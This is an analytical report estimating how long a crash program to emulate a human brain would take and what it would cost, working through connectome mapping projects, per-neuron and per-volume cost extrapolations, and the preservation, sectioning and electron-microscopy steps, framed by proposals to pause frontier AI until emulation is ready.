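# How long a crash program for human brain emulation would take, and what it would cost, without more advanced AI

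## What would be built, and what the estimate assumes

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a brain into software. A team would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, work out how those cells behave, and run the resulting model on a computer. The idea was long a subject for science fiction, but it came closer to an engineering proposal when *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the capabilities it would need. Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses, the junctions between brain cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, and a whole human brain has about 1.2 million times that volume.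 Much of the estimate of time and cost therefore concerns repeating a known process about a million times, while the rest concerns steps that nobody yet knows how to do, which are harder to price.

### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It collects input on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough input arrives at nearly the same moment, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse of voltage, or spike, down an outgoing fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with use. Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories lie largely in those changes, which is why some people hope to find a person's memories in the anatomy of a dead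 brain.

A connectome is a complete map of the synapses between neurons. It does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the wiring changes with experience. Biologists have had a connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, since 1986, but they still cannot reproduce the worm faithfully in software.

Four animals serve as yardsticks:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume (cubic millimetres) |
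|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 |
| Mouse | 70 million | roughly 250 billion | about 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | about 1.2 million |

Most of these figures come from the survey's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The mouse brain volume is rounded up from 420–460 cubic millimetres. The mouse synapse count is the density in one well-studied piece of cortex, about 500 million per cubic millimetre, multiplied by the volume of the whole brain.

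A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, because its neurons are packed about half as densely. This affects the budget because imaging and data storage grow with volume, while much of the later work grows with the number of neurons. By volume, the step from fly to mouse (12,500-fold) is larger than the step from mouse to human, so a team that had mapped a whole mouse brain would have covered more than half of the increase in volume from fly to human, measured on a logarithmic scale.

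The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains. So small a sample supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average, and a later count in five elderly women, by the same method, gave 61 to 73 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses vary even more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), by a forum analyst writing as djbinder, uses 170 trillion, while Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* allows up to a quadrillion. An error of a quarter in the neuron count would change the cost of tracing neurons by about a quarter, which is tolerable. An error in the synapse count is a bigger problem, because that count largely determines how much memory the finished model needs.

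### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator is a program that imitates the internal workings of another machine. For example, a laptop can play an old console game by reproducing what the console's processor did. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the term. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, down to a chosen level of detail.

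Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. Let a brain have state x(t) at time t. Given inputs I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state and its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of O(t). It emulates the brain only if its states can be matched to the brain's so that F is the same rule as f. Taken strictly, this would rule out any brain with chaotic dynamics, because tiny initial differences between brain and model would grow until the two diverged, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

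Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The model falls short because the diary contains so little information. A million-word diary is about six megabytes of text. By djbinder's estimate, 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each come to roughly two petabytes, some 300 million times as much. Many different brains could therefore have written the same diary.

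An emulation does not have to copy every internal cause. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory but ignores the individual currents in its circuits. This works because the computer's logic does not depend on the fine detail of the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level below which fine detail can be left out, which they call scale separation. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because small eddies keep altering large ones. If brains were like that, emulation at any practical level of detail would fail. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants placed the necessary level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of each cell.

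If the assumption holds, a team that knew every part of a brain, and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, could build a working brain without knowing how brains produce thought. Emulation is a candidate for a crash program only because of this, since a government can buy measurements in bulk but can't buy insight the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some theory would still be necessary, if only to recognise which data are relevant.

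### Three finishing lines

The cost depends heavily on what counts as finished. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible levels of success, and three of those levels can serve as the goal of a program to emulate a human brain.

The easiest target is a generic emulation that cannot learn. Its builders would assemble it from measurements of many brains, so it would not reproduce any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it show a substantial range of a living brain's basic activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. Its neurons fire and influence one another as they should, but its synapses keep the strengths they started with. Such a model would be a major scientific achievement, but it could not do a job. djbinder expects it to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

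A generic emulation that learns is much harder to build. It must show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, so its builders also need the update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over seconds to years. Because the criterion requires a capacity to learn but no particular knowledge, an emulation that began without any person's memories could arguably meet it. Such an emulation might then need a long upbringing before it was of much use.

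An individual emulation, a model of one particular person, is the hardest to build. Its activity must resemble that person's brain more closely than any other brain, and it must keep most of the person's memories and skills. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation. Builders of a generic model can fill gaps in one brain's data with data from another, but this mostly won't work for an individual model because, as djbinder argues, the differences between people lie chiefly in the wiring. An individual model therefore requires one well-preserved and almost completely traced brain, and update rules good enough that the copy does not drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom place further levels above this one, for consciousness and for being the same person as the donor, but leave them to philosophers.

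Most published figures concern the two generic emulations. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons says that his estimates do not cover a specific individual with memories and personality, and he expects the first emulations to be generic. It is less clear whether they would learn. Schons lists changes in wiring among the things that any viable emulation must include, but djbinder takes his estimates to be for a model without learning, and thinks expert timelines in general refer to running a brain for a few seconds. The web summary of the survey gives some support to djbinder's view, because its minimum requirements for an emulation include an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types and the timescale of spikes, but no rule for learning. For an individual emulation, the published dates and costs are best read as lower bounds.

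### The steps of the program

Whichever finishing line a program aims at, the work falls into seven steps.

1. Preserve. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that lock its structure in place.
2. Cut. They slice it into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), or into larger pieces if they mean to swell the tissue before imaging it.
3. Image. They photograph every piece, either with electron microscopes, which show synapses but few molecules, or with light microscopes after swelling the tissue in a gel, a method known as expansion microscopy. The images consist of voxels, small cubes about 10 nanometres on a side, and a human brain fills about 10²¹ of them.
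4. Store. Computers hold the images, or a compressed version, until software has worked through them.
5. Trace. Software divides the images into separate neurons, a task known as segmentation, and then people or other programs find and correct its errors, which is proofreading.
6. Model. Researchers turn each traced neuron into equations. For this they need a structure-to-function model, a rule that predicts how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules.
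7. Test. They run the whole, give it a simulated or robotic body, and compare its activity and behaviour with those of living brains.

Scanning destroys the brain, because no instrument can capture the necessary detail in a living one. djbinder estimates that resolving synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The best magnetic resonance imaging reaches about 100 micrometres, nearly 7,000 times too coarse in every direction. The best light microscopes for living tissue resolve about one micrometre, and only within a millimetre or so of the surface. The subject of an individual emulation must therefore be dead, or consent to die. The team also cannot re-examine the same brain if it learns afterwards that it should have stained for one more protein. djbinder concludes that any sensible program would scan and emulate at least one whole mouse, and plausibly many, before scanning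 a human brain.

The seven steps also do not have to be done one after another. To learn how structure predicts behaviour, researchers must record from living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this in worms, flies and larval zebrafish, where a team can hope to measure nearly everything in the same animal. That work can start long before anyone has a human scan, so a crash program would do it while building the microscopes.

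### Why the question arises

Interest in a date for emulation comes largely from a debate about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone such systems until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Such a pause needs a way to end. A comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) describes one plan, which is to prevent powerful AI worldwide for long enough to develop enhanced human intelligence or uploading (another name for emulation), and let the resulting people work out how to make AI safe.

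A pause on frontier AI that is meant to last until emulation arrives must hold for the whole emulation program, and a longer program gives it more time to collapse. If, for illustration, a pause had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of surviving 15 years and about a 40 percent chance of surviving 30. djbinder, who also models a moratorium with a constant risk of collapse, is sceptical of the whole plan and gives about a 1 percent chance that emulations would prove useful for safety and that the world would also coordinate on a moratorium. djbinder still regards that narrow scenario as the strongest case for investing in emulation. It would also require more than the easiest target, an emulation that cannot learn, because such an emulation could not do research.

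The estimate makes two assumptions about the program such a pause would call for. The first is crash funding, which means a central directorate would spend money on anything that would shorten the schedule. The second is frozen AI, which means AI systems would remain available but would get no more capable than they were in December 2026.

Published dates for a human emulation range from the mid-2040s, the earliest date in djbinder's summary of expert opinion, to the late 2090s, the upper end of Schons's error bars. Cost estimates range from tens of billions to roughly hundreds of billions of dollars. djbinder's summary assumes today's modest funding, and djbinder thinks spending on the scale of current AI investment would bring the dates meaningfully closer.

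## What the fly and mouse mapping projects took

Cutting, imaging and tracing have the longest track record of the seven steps. By late 2026 researchers had mapped whole worms and flies neuron by neuron, had nearly finished a larval fish, and had imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. Nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain, so all published costs for mapping a mouse brain are forecasts, and they range from $30 million to more than $20 billion.

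| Project | Published | Extent | Recorded effort | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 neurons | a decade, by hand | complete |
| Fly hemibrain | 2020 | 25,000 neurons | 108 scientists | complete for its region |
| FlyWire (female fly brain) | 2024 | 139,255 neurons, 0.04 mm³ | 11 years; 33 person-years of proofreading | complete |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons | about 10 years; 44 person-years | complete |
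| Larval zebrafish | 2025 (activity data) | whole brain | over $10 million since 2019 | proofreading unfinished |
| MICrONS (mouse cortex) | 2025 | 1 mm³ | about $100 million | proofreading unfinished |
| Human cortex fragment | 2024 | 1 mm³, 57,000 cells | 1.4 petabytes of images | mostly not proofread |

### Worms, flies and a fish

The first worm map took a decade because people traced every cell by hand. In 2021 researchers finished mapping eight more worms after two years' work. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) puts the speed-up at forty-fold. Much of it came from better imaging and software, though the later team presumably also benefited from having a finished map to check against.

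In 2020 a team based at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, released the hemibrain, a map of part of a female fly's brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as half the brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. That is under a fifth of the fly's neurons, because the map mostly leaves out the densely packed visual lobes. The hemibrain paper had 108 authors, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2*.

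The first map of a whole adult fly brain followed in 2024. The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail* dates the start to 2013, when the neuroscientist Davi Bock and colleagues hardened a fly's brain in a chemical bath. Bock's lab then took 21 million images of it. FlyWire, the consortium that turned the images into a map, began proofreading in 2019 and published 139,255 corrected neurons in October 2024. The proofreading took about 33 person-years, equivalent to six or seven people working full time for five years. It took that long mostly because so little labor went into it each year. A hundred trained proofreaders could in principle have finished in four months.

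Researchers first released the male fly map in October 2025, according to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). They published it in *Cell* eleven months later, after what Januszewski and Jain describe as a decade-long partnership. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and has 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Imaging took only a year of that decade. Technicians cut the tissue into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The reconstruction then took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

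Human productivity in tracing did not visibly improve between the two fly projects. FlyWire's proofreaders finished about 4,200 neurons per person-year, and the male fly's team finished about 3,800. The comparison is rough, because the male map covers more anatomy and its 44 person-years may include work that FlyWire's 33 leave out. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents a third map, of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. Several groups are becoming able to make fly maps, which was not true in 2020.

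The larval zebrafish would be the first vertebrate on the list. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. That is at least $140 per recorded neuron, including the activity recordings. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026, but Januszewski and Jain released only a preliminary version that September and described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

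### A cubic millimetre of cortex

MICrONS, a program of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, set out in 2016 to record and then map one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with a budget reported at about $100 million. The main results came out in April 2025. An average cubic millimetre of mouse brain holds about 140,000 neurons, as many as a whole fly brain, but a single large neuron in mouse cortex, measured from the tip of its axon to the tip of a dendrite, is about as long as the entire fly brain, according to the Simons Foundation's article. Many of the fibres in a one-millimetre cube therefore start or end outside it, and proofreading cannot complete them. Even within the cube, proofreading is still going on, according to Schons.

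The human fragment is about the same size. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Software did nearly all of the tracing. The project shows that the method works on human tissue, but it doesn't establish the cost of a finished human map, because the map of this fragment is still unfinished.

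### The attempts at larger mouse volumes

The next planned step was BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million program that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. One of its centres, at Harvard, plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and map the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. Its grant record, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), lists $3.3 million for that year and describes a whole mouse brain as 50 times larger than the planned volume. A second centre, listed at $5.6 million in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, is developing a pipeline for a whole mouse brain.

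Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* projects that the Harvard centre will produce 10,000 terabytes over five years, at 50 terabytes a day. At that rate the microscopes would need only 200 days. The rest of the five years must go to preparing tissue, getting the machines to work reliably and processing the images, as in the fly projects. More microscopes alone would not have shortened the fly projects much.

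Congress has since cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the NIH program behind CONNECTS, from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and about $321 million in 2025. The initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025), a ten-year roadmap, mentions CONNECTS as a database to build and as a source of existing knowledge, but does not list a whole mouse connectome among its deliverables. In September 2026 a new call from the initiative gave applicants about a month to apply, which one former grantee called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Januszewski and Jain, whose group at Google processes images for the Harvard centre, named a portion of the mouse brain among their continuing projects that same month, but the 2033 goal of being ready for a whole mouse no longer has an obvious federal sponsor.

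Other funders are not backing a whole-brain map of a mammal either. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* proposes mapping some regions beneath the mouse's cortex. Bock has a $19 million effort under way, but it will serve many small comparative projects because Bock does not want to look for another "Mount Everest" to map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). This is a sensible choice for biology. But because nobody is making a maximum effort, the present pace is a poor guide to what one could do, and a crash program starting now would have to organise the first whole-brain map of a mammal itself.

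### Two prices for a whole mouse

The most thorough public estimate for a mouse comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical charity. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* sets a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and says that manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The cost breakdown is harder to pin down, because the people who quote it do not agree:

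- Schons gives $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole would take up to 17 years.
- Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, has the same proofreading total and adds $400 million a year for two years of segmentation. But Payne also puts proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would come to $14–30 billion.
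- Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the whole estimate to $10 billion and about 15 years.

Dividing the $7–21 billion total by Wellcome's own figure of 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a believable range for trained staff with overheads. The total is therefore probably right, and the figure of $2 billion a year is probably a slip or a peak rate. With imaging and segmentation included, mapping the mouse brain would cost roughly $8–22 billion.

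Even that may be low. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years work out to just under three hours for each of 70 million neurons, while Schons puts proofreading for one rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. Part of the gap may be because more than half of a mouse's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which should be much quicker to check than the big cortical cells that people usually time, but it's hard to say whether this explains all of it. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* gives a much lower estimate of the labour, "hundreds of person years" for a mouse by conventional methods. That is at least a hundred times less than Wellcome's figure and only about ten times what the two flies took. It seems much too optimistic, since a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and most of them are larger and more branched.

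Proofreading a mouse brain by hand would take 100,000 person-years, which a crash program could pay for. It would need 20,000 proofreaders for five years, an enormous hiring effort but a possible one. A human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same rate it would take 120 million person-years, and no program could hire that many people.

Schons claimed in 2026 that recent advances have opened a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with Wellcome's figure in the billions. The claim rests on three developments. Expansion microscopy would replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Protein barcodes, from the nonprofit E11 Bio, would give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so that software could recognise the same cell in different places. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, would remove most of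 the remaining errors.

Much of this comes from Payne's roadmap, which E11 Bio published in December 2024. Payne predicted a hundred-fold cut in cost and a whole mouse map within five years. Payne expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, and better software to cut the cost of segmentation to between a tenth and a hundredth. Using the figures above, imaging would then cost about $30 million and segmentation $8–80 million. A $100 million budget would leave at most about $60 million for proofreading, which was originally estimated at $7–21 billion. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million therefore depends on eliminating more than 99 percent of manual proofreading.

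If proofreading costs instead fell by a factor of 80, which is Schons's figure for PATHFINDER, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million and the whole mouse brain project $125–370 million. Schons's essay also gives a second price that agrees better with this arithmetic, "the low hundreds of millions" for a first mouse brain and tens of millions for each later one. Schons attributes the difference to up-front costs, chiefly microscopes. Marblestone and Payne go lower still, to nearly $30 million, which on these numbers would pay only for the imaging.

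The five-year schedule is also demanding. Payne's plan calls for the imaged volume to grow roughly tenfold every year and reach 500 cubic millimetres at the end of 2029. That implies half a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026, 5 by the end of 2027 and 50 by the end of 2028. The number of distinct barcodes also has to grow, because the 18 labels that Payne demonstrated allow only 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations, and a mouse has 70 million neurons. Payne's targets are easy to check, and a crash program should watch them closely, because a miss in 2027 would be early evidence that the $100 million figure is wrong.

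Earlier forecasts were all longer. Soon after the hemibrain appeared, John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation that a team could "grind through" a mouse brain in a decade or two with the methods then available, and that better methods were at least five years off. In the same article, the physicist Winfried Denk estimated that imaging alone would take at least three years, if everything went perfectly the first time. In April 2025, The New York Times (2025) reported that a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because only the short ones assume that technology improves. The length of a crash program would therefore depend on how much of that improvement money could buy.

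### From dollars per neuron to a human brain

People often extrapolate these figures to humans using the cost of mapping one neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, or about $5 million for the whole animal, and about $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish. Schons also uses $100 for small animals in general. At today's $100, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron it would cost $86 billion, and at one cent about $0.9 billion, which is why Schons names one cent as the price at which a billion-dollar human connectome becomes possible.

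From 1986 to 2024 the cost per neuron fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. At that rate it would fall from $100 to $1 around 2058 and reach one cent in the early 2090s. Starting instead from $1,000 for a rodent neuron, which is closer to what a human brain requires, it wouldn't reach $1 until the mid-2070s. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million works out at $1.43 per neuron. To get there from $1,000 in five years, the cost would have to halve about every six months, ten times as fast as it has so far. The historical trend therefore can't be cited as support for a $100 million mouse map, which would require a break from that trend.

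There is a more basic difficulty, which is that a neuron is a poor unit of work. A worm neuron is a short, barely branched fibre, while a neuron in mouse cortex can have thousands of partners spread over much of the brain. The price went up, not down, when the field moved from flies to rodents. Volume makes a useful second measure, since imaging and storage depend on it:

| Case | Total cost | Per neuron | Per cubic millimetre |
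|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $5 million | $16,500 | $2.5 billion |
| Fly at recent prices | $14 million | $100 | $350 million |
| Mouse, manual proofreading alone | $70 billion | $1,000 | $140 million |
| Mouse, Wellcome estimate | $8–22 billion | $115–315 | $16–44 million |
| Mouse, 2026 claim | $100 million | $1.43 | $200,000 |
| Human at $1 per neuron | $86 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Human at one cent per neuron | $0.9 billion | $0.01 | $720 |

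The gain from worm to fly is 165-fold per neuron but only about seven-fold by volume. The true gain by volume is larger, because the worm's volume here includes its whole body, most of which is not nervous tissue. The choice of unit changes the apparent rate of progress by a factor of about twenty, which casts doubt on any extrapolation from the fly's 140,000 neurons to the human's 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. Only the first two rows describe whole nervous systems that anyone has mapped, and even their prices are estimates. FlyWire alone drew on American and British research agencies, a charity, Princeton University, Google and Amazon, and a per-neuron price can easily leave out the salaries and computing that such partners contribute.

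Costs fell between the worm and the fly because software took over most of the tracing that people used to do. The low cost forecasts for the mouse depend on software taking over nearly all of the rest. If it does, there will be almost no labour left to cut, and the total cost can't fall below that of the physical work. For the mouse, that minimum is about $30 million, the cost of imaging with light microscopes on Payne's assumptions. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the same imaging would cost about $72 billion before any bulk discount.

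A price of about $1 per neuron for a human brain is plausible if automated proofreading succeeds and light microscopy gets as cheap as its developers hope. Schons reaches a similar figure by multiplying the cost of the mouse connectome by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones. Scaling the mouse's $100 million price by number of neurons gives $120 billion, and scaling it by volume gives $240 billion. One cent per neuron has no such support. Even if everything else were free, imaging would have to be some 80 times cheaper than Payne's forecast. That price also leaves only $720 to cut, photograph, store and trace each cubic millimetre, which produces about a petabyte of images.

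## Preserving, cutting and imaging a human brain

Technicians must fix, cut, stain and image the whole brain before anyone can trace its neurons. Laboratories can already do each step on small samples, though the size of those samples varies enormously. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) compares the main imaging methods by speed and price. Most figures in the table come from that paper or from Zanichelli and colleagues.

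| Job | Largest sample so far | A human brain is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving synapses throughout | whole pig brain | roughly 10 times |
| Staining with heavy metals | whole mouse brain | 2,400 times |
| Swelling three- or fourfold | whole mouse brain | 2,400 times |
| Electron microscopy of synapses | about 1 mm³ | 1.2 million times |
| X-ray imaging finer than 100 nm | 0.06 mm³ | 20 million times |
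| Swelling 16-fold, imaging and tracing | 0.001 mm³ | 1.2 billion times |

The lowest forecasts of imaging cost depend on the method in the last row, which has the shortest record.

### Preservation

Brain cells begin to break down within minutes of losing blood flow. Technicians halt the decay with a fixative, usually an aldehyde, which bonds neighbouring proteins together. Fixative would take days or weeks to soak through to the centre of a human brain, so technicians pump it through the blood vessels instead, a process called perfusion. After the heart stops, clots and swelling soon block the smallest vessels, and the tissue beyond them gets no fixative.

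The best results come from pigs. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit, offered a prize for preserving the connectome of a whole large mammal's brain. The winning pig brain came from Robert McIntyre, who fixed it with aldehydes and then stored it at very low temperature. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* has electron microscope images of samples from it. McIntyre connected the pumps while the anaesthetised pig was still alive, which would not be legal with a person.

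In 2026 the company Nectome adapted the procedure for use after death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the team preserved neurons, synapses and membranes in fine detail in whole pig brains, using a protocol meant to follow physician-assisted death. According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the team found that washing out the blood and pumping in fixative must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

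Ordinary donors rarely meet that deadline. *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025), a study of 77 people who had left their bodies to research, describes consistently good perfusion as hard to achieve. Earlier studies had linked longer delays after death to worse results. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, notes that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and can make electron microscope images unusable. A recent review, *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*, finds the best rationale for shortening the delay and tuning the pumping pressure. Most other remedies remain experimental in people.

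A crash program could avoid much of this trouble by choosing its donors. It would recruit people planning an assisted death, keep a surgical team in the next room, preserve dozens of brains and examine small samples from each before picking one. This would cost little compared with the imaging. Preservation therefore probably won't determine the schedule or the budget for a generic emulation. Emulating a particular person is riskier, because the team gets only one attempt at preserving that person's brain.

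The fixing recipe must also suit the steps that follow. Assessors judged the prize-winning pig brain by electron microscopy. The best expansion results come from mice fixed with a solution that already contained acrylamide, an ingredient of the gel that later swells the tissue. A program planning to expand a human brain would need to show early that one recipe can both preserve a large brain and let it swell evenly.

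### Cutting and staining

No microscope can take a whole human brain, so technicians must first cut it into blocks. Pieces about 1 millimetre thick have routinely given good results, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but smooth cuts get harder to make as brains get bigger. A human brain would yield about 1.2 million cubes of that size, and an axon running 10 centimetres would cross roughly 100 cuts. If software matched the two sides of a cut correctly 99 percent of the time, it would follow only 37 percent of such axons from end to end. At 99.9 percent, it would follow 90 percent of them. Tracing the long fibres that connect distant regions therefore depends heavily on the quality of the cuts, though protein barcodes would make bad cuts less harmful.

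For electron microscopy, a machine then shaves each block into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick. One automated cutter collects more than 4,000 sections a day on a moving tape. If each section measured 3 by 3 millimetres, a size that other groups have cut reliably, the machine would cut 1.44 cubic millimetres a day. A human brain would yield about 3.3 billion such sections, and Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 cutters would take 11.4 years. That is about 2,300 machine-years, which is small compared with the imaging. Lost sections are a bigger worry than speed. An axon passes through 25,000 sections per millimetre, and although software can often trace it across one missing section, it may lose the axon when several in a row are missing.

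Staining methods for electron microscopy are more developed. Technicians soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make membranes visible under the microscope, and the metals can now penetrate a whole mouse brain evenly. Blocks of human brain would be far smaller.

Expansion microscopy needs far fewer cuts, but Collins and colleagues find no proper method yet for making them. The material that would hold fresh tissue steady under a blade may also stop it from swelling afterwards. Once the tissue has swollen, the gel is soft and elastic and cuts badly. Leaving the brain whole is not practical either, because a human brain swollen 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long. One group avoided cutting by using a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light, which let them image the top layer, remove it and image the next. They imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, which handles smell, in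 ten days. At only twofold expansion, the images were sharp enough to follow axons but not to make out some dendrites and synapses.

The thickness of the tissue is another problem. High-expansion protocols take four or five days, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in, and they usually start from sheets 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A 1-millimetre block is about 17 times thicker. Diffusion time grows with the square of the thickness, so simple soaking would take nearly 300 times as long. Researchers have expanded whole mouse brains three- and fourfold, but nobody has shown that a 1-millimetre block can swell 16-fold without distortion. A program limited to thin sheets would have to handle perhaps 20 million pieces instead of 1.2 million.

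### Electron microscopy

The size of the imaging job follows from one formula:

microscope-years = brain volume ÷ volume that one microscope images in a year

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but moving the stage, changing samples and making repairs reduce the sustained rate to 100–200 million. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would take about 80 years to image it, equivalent to the twenty microscopes working for four years that Zanichelli and colleagues give. The Wellcome estimate is twenty microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. Scaling these figures up by 2,400 for a human brain gives 190,000 to 240,000 microscope-years.

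The same survey also contains a less favourable figure. A project led by the Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues infer from this that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, which scales to 480,000 to 600,000 for a human brain.

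Even this estimate may be too low. The Allen project is using two microscopes to image ten cubic millimetres, about a fiftieth of a mouse brain, so imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 100 microscopes. The survey's figure of 50 seems to assume that the project has only one. Correcting this would raise the figure for a human brain to about 1.2 million microscope-years. On the other hand, the Allen project will spend part of its five years developing its methods, so its average pace probably understates how fast an established operation could work.

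The twenty-microscope scan of a mouse is a projection, like the other mouse figures, although at least one later essay describes it as already done.

In one finished project, a 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image the human cortex fragment, and at that pace a human brain would take 1.05 million microscope-years. In another, six cheaper machines, second-hand transmission microscopes with added automation, imaged a cubic millimetre in six months, which scales to 3.6 million microscope-years. The best figure in Collins and colleagues' comparison is 333,333, for an improved transmission microscope at Princeton that steers its beam across nine image tiles before the stage has to move. That figure appears to be for a microscope that never stops. The Princeton group expected its four microscopes, running 65 percent of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, or about 490,000 microscope-years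 for a human brain. Half a million therefore seems a fair planning figure for electron microscopy with current machines, and 190,000 an optimistic one.

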